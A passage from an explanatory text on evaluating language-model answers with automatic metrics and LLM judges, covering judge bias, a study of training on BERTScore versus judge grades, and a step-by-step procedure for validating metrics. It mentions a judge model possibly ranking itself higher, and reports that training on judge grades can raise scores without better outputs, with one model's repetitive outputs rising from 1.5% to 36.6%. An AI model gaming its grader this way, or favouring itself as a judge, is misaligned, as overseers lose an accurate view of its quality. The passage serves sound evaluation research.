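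A judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank models well, because averaging reduces random errors. Errors of about half a point per answer shrink to about 0.034 points (0.5/√222) when averaged over 222 questions. Averaging does not remove a consistent preference for one model's style.

Qwen3-14B, the study's other judge, seems to have had such a preference. Its average grade was 41.5% of the maximum, closer to the experts' 39.7% than Sol's 33.4%. Yet it ranked the models less accurately, with a correlation of 0.82, and put GPT-OSS 120B second where the experts put it eleventh. In one question, a man in a bright shirt gives a friend a phone number. When asked where he got "this number", he names a vintage shop, because "number" can also mean a garment. GPT-OSS explained the joke with a vinyl record and a song about a gardener, neither of which appears in the question. Qwen gave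 this explanation full marks, while Sol gave it none.

Sol ranked itself above Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the experts ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro higher. This may be self-preference, though the different answers could also explain it. The experts' grades are also limited, because Foster and colleagues let the experts see the models' names and collected only one grade per answer.

### Training on the metric

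If a metric measures quality, training a model to score higher on it should improve the output by some other measure. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) tests this on a task quite different from question answering. A model reconstructs a short text from the internal numbers that another language model produced when it read the text. For each text, the researchers sampled eight reconstructions, picked the best and the worst by a metric, and trained the model to prefer the best. In separate runs, the metric was BERTScore or an LLM judge's grade for how well the reconstruction answered a question about the text's gist or about a detail.

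| Metric used in training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge's gist grade | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Judge's detail grade | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore lowered the two content grades by 0.007 and 0.003. Both drops are smaller than the variation of about 0.01 between repeated runs of a related experiment, so it is safer to conclude that the training didn't help. BERTScore didn't rise, so the model had not learned to exploit it. The fine-tuned models in *PETQA* are a clearer warning, because their BERTScores rose while their factuality mostly fell. However, Kim's team trained them on vets' replies, not on the metric.

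Training on the judge's grades had the opposite effect, raising both content grades and lowering BERTScore. Choosing between the four versions by BERTScore would therefore have meant rejecting the two best. But the same judge supplied the training signal and the final grades, and a model can learn to get higher grades from a particular judge without producing better outputs. Zhao and colleagues also trained on a mixture of both grades and a count of matching names and numbers. After four rounds, one model's content grade had risen from 0.389 to 0.624, but the share of its outputs that consisted largely of repeated phrases had also risen, from 1.5% to 36.6%.

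An evaluator can get much of the same information without any training. One model answers each question several times, the metric picks one answer per question, and people grade those picks and a random selection of the other answers for correctness. If the metric's picks are correct no more often than the random ones, its scores carry little information about correctness for that model. Because every answer comes from the same model, differences in style between models can't affect the result.

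### A procedure for choosing a metric

These checks form a procedure that starts with the cheap ones, so the evaluator can discard bad metrics before paying people to mark answers.

1. Write down what counts as correct before looking at any ranking. Decide in particular what to do with partial answers, false extras and correct answers that differ from the reference.
2. Score one fixed sentence against every reference, and score real answers against the wrong questions. Drop any metric that gives these nearly as much as it gives real answers.
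3. Take about 50 correct answers and make two altered copies of each. One copy changes the fact that the question asks for and keeps the wording. The other keeps the fact and changes the length and phrasing. The first change should lower the score much more than the second.
4. Have people mark about 300 answers from each of at least three models without seeing the models' names. Include models that write differently and models that seem close in ability. Have two people mark some of the answers, to find out how often people disagree.
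5. For each model, subtract the share of answers that people marked correct from the metric's average. These errors may be large, but they should be similar across models. If a right-or-wrong grader disagrees with people on 10% of answers, in both directions equally, 300 answers give its average error a standard error of √(0.10/300), or 1.8 points. For the difference between two models it is 2.6 points, so this sample can reveal a bias of about 5 points but not one of 2. (For a metric on another scale, such as BERTScore, compare its scores for correct answers from each model instead.)
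6. Check the order of the top few models separately from the overall correlation. If anyone will use the scores of single answers, for example to find a model's mistakes, check agreement on single answers as well.
7. Look at model size last. If a larger model scores below a smaller one from the same family and recipe, read the answers on which they differ.

If every metric is ruled out, the human marks from step 4 can be used to rank the models. For two models that are each right about 70% of the time, 300 marked answers per model are enough to detect a difference of roughly 8 points.
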